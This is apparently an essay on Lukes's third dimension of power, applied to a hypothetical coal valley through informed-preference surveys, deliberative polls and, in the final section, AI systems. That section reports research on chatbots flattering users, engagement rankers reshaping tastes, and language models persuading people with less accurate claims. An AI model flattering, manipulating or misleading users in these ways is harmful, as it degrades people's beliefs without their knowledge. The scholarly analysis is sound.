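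An experiment can give a much better estimate of what people would want if they knew more. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, gave randomly chosen respondents facts that bear directly on a policy, such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. He then compared their opinions with those of people who had not received the facts. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, in unmeasured traits as well as measured ones. He found that many Americans would hold different views if they knew these facts, and that general political knowledge was a poor substitute for them. The facts changed opinions most among people who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they could see what a new fact implied.

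The researcher could copy this design by telling a random half of the miners what the dust does, then asking all of them about ventilation. This would work even if the company had hidden the danger from every miner, whereas the statistical method needs some informed miners to learn from. But miners who had just heard about the danger from a stranger might not believe it, or might need months to work out what it meant for them.

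In a more recent experiment, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on their party's position when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder about politics did not measurably reduce this reliance. If the same is true in the valley, the researcher would learn more about the miner's interests by showing him an X-ray than by urging him to reflect.

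A researcher might also pay people to inform themselves. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier model this in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), for a planner with unlimited money. The planner asks each person to predict the average amount that participants will say they would pay for something, and offers a large reward for accuracy. Each person then states their own amount, under rules that determine whether they get to buy it. The reward gives people a reason to learn until their remaining mistakes no longer have a common source, so the mistakes cancel out in the average.

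In favourable cases, this reveals the average value that informed people would put on the thing. But Camara and colleagues prove that no scheme can give similar guarantees for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a fixed price. The result for averages also assumes that everybody can discover their value with finite effort. That is doubtful for the miner when a company controls the newspaper, the school and the doctor.

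### Whom do the informed listen to?

People who do well on political quizzes have usually spent more time with newspapers, broadcasts and politicians. The political scientist John Zaller found in 1992 that they are also better at accepting messages that fit their outlook and rejecting the rest. Survey estimates of what people would want if they knew more may therefore describe more partisan voters.

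Ahlstrom-Vij answers that, in Zaller's account, elites don't indoctrinate people. People choose among the positions elites offer according to their own interests, experiences and values, and informed people are better at finding the position that suits them. This is a good answer if people's values are their own, but Lukes asks where those values come from. The miners who know most about county politics may be those who read the company's paper most carefully. If so, a researcher who set every miner's knowledge score to the maximum would predict more approval of the company, and would mistake the effect of the company's influence for the effect of being better informed.

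Economic policy gives a real example of this uncertainty. In Bet On It's *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, the economist Bryan Caplan says that informed opinion is generally more socially liberal and economically conservative than actual opinion, and makes clear that he likes this result. Robert Erikson, a political scientist who reviewed Althaus's work, was not convinced by it. In Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan picks out a passage about the informed electorate's greater support for free markets. The estimate would be the same whether well-informed people understand markets better or have absorbed the outlook of the people and institutions that informed them.

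The absence of an information effect is equally hard to interpret. *Do We Live in a "Post-Truth" Era?* found that information effects in American surveys shrank between 2004 and 2016 on immigration, gun laws and same-sex adoption. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as some evidence that facts had come to matter less to people's opinions. A researcher who looked only at the small gap between actual and estimated informed opinion might conclude that people already wanted what they would want if they knew more. She would find no gap at all in a valley where the company had persuaded the informed and the uninformed alike.

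### What the method can detect

Informed-preference surveys work best when a person is wrong about the means to something he wants. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a voter who supports cutting immigration only because he thinks it will help the economy. If he learned that it would not, he would probably say that the policy was not what he had really wanted. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that a person's real preferences are his informed ones. The same reasoning applies to a miner in the valley who opposes ventilation because he thinks the dust is harmless and the fans would cost him his job. This is the part of the third dimension that the method can reach, provided that the researcher tests the relevant facts. The survey can show only that the miner is mistaken, so the researcher also needs other evidence that the company contributed to his mistake.

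The method is less useful for any one miner than for miners as a group. An estimate of 80 per cent support means that four in five men like him would want the law, but he may be the one who would not. Caplan points out that what a statistician treats as random error in such a model may be a person's own taste. This matters little for an election, where everyone has to live with the same result, but more for a researcher who wants to say that the company has power over this particular man.

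The estimate can also reflect fear. The researcher assumes that people tell the interviewer what they want, but a well-informed miner may say he is content because he fears the company that owns his house. If most informed miners do this, she will conclude that knowledge makes no difference to what miners want. At best, she learns what miners would say if they knew more but still rented from the company.

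The method cannot identify a desire that power has shaped, because the researcher holds much about the person constant. Althaus's models held religion, party, occupation and education constant, and Ahlstrom-Vij defends this because the estimate would otherwise be about a different person. If a miner thinks obeying his employer is a religious duty, the researcher predicts his informed opinion from the opinions of well-informed miners of the same religion, which the same sermons may have shaped.

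## Do deliberative polls reveal people's real interests?

A deliberative poll gives people information, whereas setting every miner's quiz score to the maximum in an equation only simulates what the miners would think if they were informed. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling, in which organisers bring together a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to argue, and ask for their opinions before and after. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) present it as a way to give everyone an equal say and get people to deliberate, two aims that have often conflicted in democratic reform.

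In the valley, the researcher could take a random sample of miners to a hotel for a weekend, show them the evidence on dust, let them question the company's doctor and the union's, and then ask whether they wanted ventilation. She would no longer have to guess what informed miners would say.

### How the method works

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room, described in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from a nationally representative panel. It also recruited a control group of 844 people, who answered essentially the same questionnaires without attending. Before seeing any material, the participants rated 47 policy proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health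 care and foreign policy from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").

The participants then received a briefing with arguments for and against each option. An advisory committee whose members held different views had checked it for balance and accuracy. The organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, each with a moderator, and the groups stayed together until Sunday. Group discussions alternated with sessions in which the whole sample questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Just before leaving, everyone filled in the questionnaire again. The groups did not have to agree. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* explains that participants in such polls do not vote at the end because no authority is waiting for their decision.

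The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway, because of the news or because people had answered the same questions twice. The organisers subtract that change from the change among the participants to estimate what the public would think if it had seriously considered the arguments. The poll makes this counterfactual about millions of people partly observable by having 523 of them consider the arguments.

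### A weekend away from the company

Lukes did not explain how to arrange for people to choose under relative autonomy, and Fishkin's procedure supplies much of that detail. For a few days the miner hears no company preacher and reads no company newspaper. He learns what the dust does and meets people who disagree with him. He then gives his own answer, which partly addresses Ted Benton's complaint that the observer has to choose for him.

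But the miner still rents his house from the company, and he goes home to it on Sunday. If he suspects that the manager will see his questionnaire, he may write that he is content. The poll weakens the company's control over information but not its control over jobs and houses. In Geuss's terms, the poll comes closer to meeting the test of perfect knowledge than the test of optimal conditions.

Balance also differs from independence. Fishkin wants competing arguments to get a fair hearing, whoever makes them, whereas Lukes wants to know what people would choose without the influence of one particular party. If the company falsely claims that the dust is harmless, a briefing that gives this claim as much space as the doctor's evidence preserves some of the influence the researcher is trying to remove. A good vetting committee would strike out the claim as inaccurate, but only if somebody outside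 the company knew the truth.

### How far opinion moved

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised, because many Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 20 of them. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. Participants moved to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right on the economy, so they did not simply adopt one party's programme.

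By July 2020, ten months later, the participants had moved much of the way back toward their original policy attitudes. When they are compared with the control group, the long-term effect on those attitudes seems to have disappeared.

In October 2020, however, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls did and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate, although they had not improved at this by the day they left Dallas.

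A raw gap between two groups may partly reflect who was in them, so the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their characteristics in 2019, including their party and their opinions of both candidates. The model was accurate for most participants. Its main error was to underpredict votes for Biden among people who had started at or slightly to the left of the centre, especially those without a college degree. This is better evidence than the headline gap that the weekend changed some votes, and it suggests that the change came from a limited group. People in the middle were also 6.4 points more likely than similar controls to say they would vote at all, but that difference could be due to chance.

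It is hard to say which of these opinions reveals the participants' real interests. Fishkin and colleagues expected attitudes to revert, because memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media. They argue that this does not matter if the purpose is to advise a government, which needs to know what people think when they have just weighed the arguments. It does matter to the researcher in the valley. If the miner wants ventilation on Sunday and has lost interest by the following summer, the company's influence may have taken hold again, as Lukes would predict, or the influence of the weekend may have worn off. It would help to ask him what he remembers. If he has forgotten what the dust does, she can learn little about his interests from his change of mind. If he remembers, he may be afraid, or he may have decided that he would rather have the money.

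Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has since applied the method to AI regulation. According to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed the proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as workplaces, health care and housing. The Colorado samples could reveal only large effects. Simply comparing percentages between groups of 52 and 67 people gives a margin of error of about 18 points, though asking the same people twice makes the estimate more precise. The deliberation also covered only what rules people want for AI systems, and did not examine whether such systems had influenced what they want.

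### What changes people's minds

Averages can hide how opinion changes. Suppose a group of miners ends the weekend closer together than it began. Everyone may have edged towards the middle and kept his place in the order, so that the most loyal man is still the most loyal. Or some loyal men may have become critics while some critics came round to the company. The second pattern looks more like reconsideration, and the first more like drifting with the group. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, distinguish them with a statistic called Kendall's rank correlation, or τ. They take every pair of people and check whether the one who gave a proposal the higher rating before the event still did so afterwards:

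τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that switched) / all pairs

If nobody's rank changes, τ is 1, even if everybody's rating has changed. If the second set of ratings is unrelated to the first, τ is about 0.

They applied this to two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed harm and governance in the metaverse, and in 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Participants changed places more than controls did on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second, but the effect was small. On a typical question in 2022, τ was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls, which means that about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order among participants, compared with 65 per cent among controls.

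The figure for the controls is more surprising. They had no briefing or discussion, yet about a third of all pairs switched places between one survey and the next, when pure chance would have switched half. Many people evidently had no firm opinion about the metaverse to begin with. The share of participants answering "no opinion" fell from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent after they deliberated, compared with a fall from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent among the controls. On a subject like this, a deliberative poll may help people form a preference but reveal very little about one they already had. The same could be true in a valley where, as Gaventa suspected, people have had so little practice in politics that their views are unformed.

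Goyal and colleagues studied what persuades people at a third event, in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 online groups. A language model coded 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes, or introduced new ideas. Such coding is rough, since four graduate students who judged the stance of 40 of the statements all agreed on only 15. The model's judgements were, however, at least as close to the consensus as a typical student's.

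People moved towards the view they heard most in their own group. If one group's statements were neutral on average and another's were halfway between neutral and fully supportive, the second group's average rating rose by about 0.8 points more on the ten-point scale. Some of this may be because people who changed their minds while reading the briefing then spoke in favour. But participants who said nothing about a proposal also shifted, by about three-quarters as much, and they can't have influenced the discussion by speaking. The organisers had assigned people to groups at random, so a person's final opinion depended partly on chance. Two miners with the same history and the same briefing might go home with different opinions because one of them had sat with a persuasive union man.

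Support had a stronger effect when speakers backed it with examples or anecdotes, whereas new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. This reading is generous, because an anecdote can persuade without being typical. A miner who describes his brother's ruined lungs has given an example, and so has a miner who describes a grandfather who worked in the dust for fifty years and lived to ninety. The result also does not show that facts are unimportant, because everyone had already received the briefing, and the most important information may have had its effect before anybody spoke.

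### Who chooses the questions?

Yoram Gat, who favours choosing political decision-makers by lot, doubts that deliberation alone determines what people come to believe. In *The deliberative transformation* (Equality by Lot, 2026), he asks whether opinions would have changed differently if the organisers had run the discussion, presented the information or worded the topic in another way. If so, the result partly reflects the organisers' decisions.

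Fishkin's safeguards are a reasonable answer to deliberate bias. Committee members with opposing views are likely to notice a slanted briefing, and experts who disagree can correct each other in front of the participants. The safeguards are less effective against the omission of an option that nobody on the committee thinks to raise. In the valley, the mine manager and a union official might agree on a balanced summary of the case for ventilation without either suggesting that the miners buy the mine. Bachrach and Baratz would recognise this as a way of keeping an issue off the agenda, and it could happen without any bad faith.

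Meta's part in the two online polls raises a similar concern, because the company was helping to consult the public about its own products, much as the coal company might help pay for the miners' weekend. The participants had balanced briefings and random groups, and their opinions may have been entirely their own. But a researcher studying whether Meta had influenced what people want could not treat these conditions as independent of Meta.

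Organisers can also distort a result when they report it. In a comment on Equality by Lot's *The ideology behind the notion of the deliberative transformation*, a volunteer moderator describes a two-day meeting of 26 people about recovery in the Palisades area of Los Angeles. The meeting's leaders mixed their own advocacy into the moderating. The volunteer thought this had made little difference, but the draft report left out one of the three parts of the group's recommendation. Such an omission is much harder in a deliberative poll because participants answer the same questionnaire before and after deliberating.

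Another commenter suggests a more demanding test for decisions as important as Britain's referendum on the European Union. The organisers could split 6,000 people into ten juries of 600, give them the same arguments, and see whether they reached the same result. If the results differed widely, none of them would be good evidence of what the public really wants. The organisers would also need to vary the briefing to meet Gat's objection, since ten juries with the same slanted briefing could all agree.

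### Pressure, silence and the people who stay away

People may change what they say to fit in with a group. Deliberative polls reduce this risk because participants do not have to reach a verdict. In the 2022 poll with Meta, disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with only two in the control group, so discussion did not simply push everyone towards the same view. A commenter on Gat's essay cites a study of mock juries in which only a quarter of the jurors favoured second-degree murder before discussion, although legal experts largely thought it the right verdict. Most of the juries then chose it. The commenter takes this as evidence that arguing improves judgement, while an opponent suspects that pressure to agree explains the result. Legal experts could endorse an answer to the murder case, but no expert can say in the same sense whether the miner should care more about obedience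 or about a vote at work.

Participants within a group also have unequal influence. In the student event, 28 per cent of participants on average said nothing about a given proposal, even though the software kept a queue of speakers and cut each one off after 45 seconds. The silent participants' opinions still changed, so people who talked more had more influence. Random assignment might also put the miner in the same group as his foreman, and even with a speaking limit he would know that the foreman decides his shifts.

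People who agree to attend a deliberative poll may differ from those who decline. At the start of America in One Room, the participants did no better or worse than the controls on five of seven political knowledge questions, and they were no more open to people who strongly disagreed with them. This is reassuring, but the controls had also agreed to answer a series of political surveys, so the comparison cannot show what people who refuse altogether are like. In the valley, the poll would probably miss the miners the researcher set out to study, because frightened miners would stay at home and so would contented ones, who have little reason to give up a weekend to discuss a company they like.

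Finally, a weekend may be too short to change deeply held beliefs. The large shifts in Dallas show that people can change their minds within days about policies that divide the parties, but many may have taken their original positions from their party without much thought. A miner who learned from childhood that good men respect their betters is unlikely to give up that belief in a weekend, so if he keeps it, that is weak evidence that the belief is his own. The women's groups that Lukes discussed in Andhra Pradesh did change their members' attitudes to deference, but those women kept meeting in the places where they lived.

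### Is a considered opinion truer?

Many doctors and ethicists think that when a patient is unable to decide about treatment, others should choose what he would have chosen if he could make an informed decision. Fishkin's method seems to offer something similar for a whole public. The analogy is imperfect because the patient cannot express a considered choice, whereas the public has usually expressed an opinion already, which the result of the poll would override. Competent patients receive the information and decide for themselves, but in a poll only 500 people receive it, and everyone else's informed opinion is inferred from theirs.

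Gat's second essay attacks the idea that opinions after deliberation reveal people's true values and interests. If they do, Gat argues, then ordinary citizens who have not deliberated are unfit to represent themselves, and society needs an enlightened group to lead them to those values and interests. Gat disputes the claim that people often hold firm views and then, after a properly organised discussion, firmly hold opposite ones, but does not object to people seeking information they know they lack. This criticism resembles Hay's complaint that Lukes condescends to ordinary people, except that Gat directs it at discussion leaders rather than theorists.

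One commenter replies that believing some people are sometimes wrong about their interests doesn't threaten democracy, since the participants still make up their own minds. Another compares deliberation to calling in tradespeople, because a homeowner knows what the house needs but not the best way to get it. Gat answers that this homeowner has not been transformed, and that a deliberative transformation is more like calling someone to fix a light switch and ending up with the house razed for a wildlife sanctuary. The homeowner, now a naturalist, may be delighted, but family and friends would suspect manipulation. The commenter replies that a change of mind need not go so far, since a repairman might only convince the homeowner to buy a heat pump instead of mending the old heater.

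Both have a point because they are describing different changes. The homeowner with the heat pump still wants a warm house and has learned a better way to get one, so we can say that the later choice serves the person's interests better by the person's own standards. The naturalist wants something new. It may be a better life, but the new wish is not truer than the old one just because it followed a discussion. A deliberative poll records both kinds of change as movement on the same 0-to-10 scale. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people why they changed their ratings, or include separate questions about facts and values.

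The 2020 votes show why outsiders become suspicious. According to a commenter, the political theorist Mark Warren observed that participants in America in One Room became less polarised almost entirely by moving from Trump to Biden. That may be true of the votes, but policy attitudes moved both ways. Fishkin and colleagues say the parties' positions could easily be reversed in a different election. That claim would be more convincing if a similar result favoured a Republican.

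### Designing a poll to detect power

A change of opinion after deliberation shows that people would think differently if they knew more and had talked the issue over. To support a claim of third-dimensional power, a researcher must also show that a particular party kept them from thinking that way. She would have to name the party and the mechanism before the poll began, and then compare people under the party's influence with similar people outside it.

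Suppose she recruits miners from the company's valley and from another valley where a union has long published the facts about dust. She randomly gives half the men from each valley an ordinary briefing on mining policy, and the other half the same briefing plus the medical evidence. Everyone then spends the weekend in discussion. The invented figures below give the share who want ventilation even if it costs them a dollar a week.

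| | Before the weekend | After the ordinary briefing | After the briefing with medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's valley | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Other valley | 65% | 67% | 72% |

Discussion alone makes little difference here. The medical evidence makes a large difference in the company's valley and hardly any in the other, where the men already knew it, and the gap between the valleys almost closes. That is what one would expect if ignorance of the danger had kept the company's miners from wanting ventilation. The researcher would still need letters or witnesses to show that the company had caused the ignorance, since the miners might not have known simply because no doctor had ever visited. If opinion had shifted equally in both valleys, the poll would have been no evidence against the company. If the evidence had changed nobody's mind in the company's valley, the researcher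 could not tell from the poll whether the men were afraid, valued their wages more, or had learned to think of dust as part of a man's work.

She would have to hold the event outside the valley and keep the company from learning who attended. Before the men went home, she would have to give all of them the medical evidence, because it would be wrong to send half of them back into the dust without it. This would end the comparison between the two briefings, but she could still ask the men again a year later what they wanted. If those who had moved away still wanted ventilation and those who had gone back to the company's houses had lost interest, she would have some reason to think that the company's influence had resumed.

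None of these polls had this purpose. America in One Room compared people who deliberated with people who did not, and its organisers did not set out to measure any particular party's influence on either group. In the polls with Meta, everyone who deliberated received briefing materials with arguments on both sides, and the controls received nothing, so nobody can separate the effect of any one fact from that of the whole event. But the online platform already assigns people to rooms at random, so an organiser could add a second briefing at little extra cost.

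## Do AI systems shape what people believe and want?

The coal company reached the miner through the school, the newspaper and the church. Many people now learn about the world partly through AI systems, including chatbots and the software that chooses the posts they see on social media. Suppose the miner asks a chatbot whether the dust will hurt him. An accurate answer changes his beliefs and leaves him better off. If the chatbot tells him the dust is harmless, he may go on breathing it without complaint, but the wrong answer alone does not show that anybody has exercised the third dimension of power.

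### What would count

To show that, a researcher would have to find a person or organisation that was responsible for the answer and could have arranged a different one. She would also have to show that the answer kept the miner from having a complaint by changing what he believed or wanted, and that this went against his interests. A chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting also changes what he wants. On Lukes's wider 2005 definition, its maker has power over him, but few people would call it domination.

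Persuasion alone therefore does not amount to Lukes's third dimension of power. When a union organiser openly persuades a miner to strike, the manager can argue back the next day. This is the ordinary politics that Dahl studied, and it would be much the same if the organiser used a chatbot. Persuasion comes closer to the third dimension when the miner does not know that anyone is trying to influence him, or never hears the other side, and so fails to notice a harm he would have objected to.

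### Who holds the power?

The chatbot's answer may reflect decisions by the developer that trained the model, and possibly by a business that wrote instructions for it or a government that told either of them what the chatbot must not say. The miner sees only the answer, and learning whose decisions shaped it would be at least as hard for him as learning who owned their land was for the residents of Clear Fork Valley.

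Lukes has said little about AI. In his new introduction to the 2026 edition of *Power*, also published in the magazine Circus Bazaar, he declines to predict AI's effects while they are still unfolding, but observes that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over those without it. He insists that we attribute social power to human agents and not "to machines or algorithms". He relies partly on an argument by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that large AI models are a technology for organising what people have written, as libraries and printing are, and do not form goals of their own. He adds that the models cannot stand back from custom and judge what is moral.

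The philosopher Seth Lazar disagrees, arguing in *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) that a system very probably has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. It need not be conscious or capable of moral judgement. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are already fairly clear cases.

Lukes's reasons do not refute this, because he has never required the powerful to have sound moral judgement. The comparison with a library also fits a model that answers questions better than it fits one that works alone for hours. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) cites an estimate that by November 2025 the best model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a professional almost five hours.

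In most cases, though, Lukes and Lazar would hold the same party responsible. Suppose the software that ranks a social media feed learns, without anyone intending it, that people who feel hopeless scroll for longer, and begins to show users discouraging posts. If the platform could have discovered this by testing, Lukes can hold it responsible, as he does the drug company that sells an untested medicine. Lazar can too, as long as the platform effectively controls the system. They disagree only if nobody could have known about the effect or stopped it. Lazar could then say that the system had power over its users, whereas Lukes would have to call the result a misfortune.

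Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI calls for a fourth "face" of power beyond Lukes's three, in which systems forecast what will happen and act on the forecast before anybody makes a visible decision. Many of their examples, such as software that ranks patients by urgency, concern what people get rather than what they want. A patient at the bottom of the list still wants treatment, but if he never learns that software put him there, he has no grievance against it, and in that respect the case resembles the third dimension.

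Bahrami (2025) claims that people governed with the help of AI are often unaware of their oppression even as they supply the system with data, whereas earlier dominated groups could recognise theirs. This exaggerates the contrast with the past. Long before chatbots existed, Lukes wrote his book because he thought people often failed to recognise domination.

### How a system might change what people want

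A ranking system that developers train to win the next click can do well only by predicting what a user already likes. If they train it to maximise clicks over several months, it can also do well by changing her tastes so that she clicks more. Suppose she sees 100 posts a day and clicks on 30 if they are about local news. If they are angry political posts, she clicks on only 20 at first, but after ten days of seeing nothing else she has acquired a taste for them and clicks on 50.

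| Posts shown for a month | Clicks, days 1–10 | Clicks, days 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Angry political posts | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

A system that looks one day ahead might show a user local news, while one that looks a month ahead might show her political posts that make her angry, even if nobody at the platform wants her to be angry. Whether real systems do this depends on how easily people's tastes change and how far ahead developers train the systems to look, and outsiders seldom know either.

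A simpler version of this worry has some experimental support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings together made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme material. This could happen even if nobody's tastes changed, because a ranking can give people more of what they already wanted.

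Chatbots could influence people by agreeing with them. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to give answers that earn high ratings. If the miner says he is proud that he can stand the dust, he may rate an answer that praises his toughness above one that tells him to get an X-ray. The chatbot would then help keep him from questioning a pride he already had, and may have learned from the company. This influence would be hard to trace to anyone, since the developer may never have heard of the mine.

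Writing assistants can also shape beliefs. Lazar cites a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, which found that when people write with a model whose suggestions express political opinions, their own beliefs shift too. A user can accept a suggested sentence without hearing an argument for it. This might matter most for people whose political views are still unformed. But some writers may accept a suggestion because it puts into words what they already thought, so to tell whether their beliefs had changed, a researcher would have to record their opinions before they started and again some weeks later.

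In the remaining case, someone sets out to persuade. Developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of several replies will change a person's mind the most, and have the chatbot send that one. Researchers have tested how well this works.

### Conversations that change opinions

The largest experiments appear in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and, on average, left people 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination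 of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

When the researchers contacted people again after a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. Conversation also had a larger effect than a 200-word written message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for a larger model.

These experiments give little support to the common fear that AI will find each person's weak spot and exploit it. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

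About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive methods tended to lower accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, so invented facts do not seem to be what persuades people.

Someone who changes his mind after hearing mostly true facts resembles a participant in a deliberative poll, except that he has not heard the other side. This matters because a company's chatbot could truthfully tell the miner that his wages are above average and that ventilation would cost jobs, without mentioning the danger to his lungs. If he asks about the dust and it gives him a false answer, the researcher has a stronger case, because she can show that he was misled about a fact.

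Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than an August 2024 version that was apparently the same size, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The two versions differed in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. OpenAI may not have intended either result. But now that researchers have shown how to measure such effects, developers can no longer say they could not have known about these effects, which is the excuse Lukes allowed the early cigarette makers.

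Someone who wants to use AI to persuade people doesn't need a large company's resources either. Adding a reward model to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, in August 2025, none of the large companies' chatbots refused to argue for the side the researchers assigned.

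That experiment compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. An earlier study had found such advertisements about as persuasive as an older model. Among nearly 13,000 American participants, an advertisement increased support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower state rate of college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation increased it by 20.3. Conversations arguing against a $15 minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points. The estimate for an advertisement was 5.9 points, but it came from the earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they cannot say how much of either effect lasted. They also found that instructions to concentrate on facts made no difference overall but made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the earlier result about such instructions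 may not hold for every model.

Lin and colleagues ran similar trials with voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about six minutes of conversation moved American voters nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots moved people towards the candidate they liked less. Four points is well below the figures from the other experiments, perhaps because people have firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies.

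As Nature Asia points out, the voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the results apply to real campaigns. Because they knew, the trials were also closer to open argument than to the hidden influence Lukes had in mind. People who consult a chatbot about something else and think it is neutral might be less guarded, but they would also hear fewer arguments.

### Getting people to act

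Until recently, most such experiments measured what people said. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI model also affects what they do. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a model either about a cause, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, or about a neutral topic. They could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. Those who had discussed the cause were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

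Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. People who had discussed the cause also worked slightly harder at a clicking task that raised money for it, but this effect was weaker than the effect on signatures and was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

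Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures increased mainly among those who already had. So the chatbots largely got people to act on something they already wanted. This is almost the reverse of the third dimension, in which people fail to want something. A chatbot that can turn agreement into action might also be able to keep people who agree from acting, perhaps by assuring the miner that somebody else is dealing with the dust, but the experiments did not test this.

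The researchers paid their participants. They acknowledge that it may be hard to hold people's attention for so long in ordinary life, and that signing a petition takes little effort.

### Experiments on feeds

Researchers have altered social media feeds for real users, with mixed results. Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right* reports that a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 American election switched off Facebook's ranking algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, cites a related finding from Facebook and Instagram that showing people less material from sources that shared their politics did not make their attitudes less polarised or extreme. These findings are some evidence against Lazar's claim that ranking for engagement has shaped people's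 beliefs and desires in deeply harmful ways.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

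Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Its influence seems to have persisted, partly because users kept following accounts they had found through it. This complicates Lukes's suggestion that researchers watch what people do when control over them weakens. If a feed has already changed whom people listen to, their opinions may stay the same after it is switched off, and a researcher could mistake that for proof that it never influenced them. The null result from Facebook could have the same explanation, though the two studies concerned different platforms in different years.

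The X result is closer to the third dimension than most, because it concerns which issues people think are important, as well as their opinions on a set question. It does not show that anyone at X intended the change or that the change harmed users. A person who becomes more worried about crime may be wrong about how common it is, or may have learned of a real problem.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X in 2024, run without the platform's cooperation. Researchers used a language model to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. This shifted how warmly people felt towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale, and the effect did not detectably differ between the parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026)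 tested five alternative ranking methods, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 users. Such alternatives help to meet Lukes's condition that the powerful could have acted differently, since a platform that knows about them has chosen not to use them.

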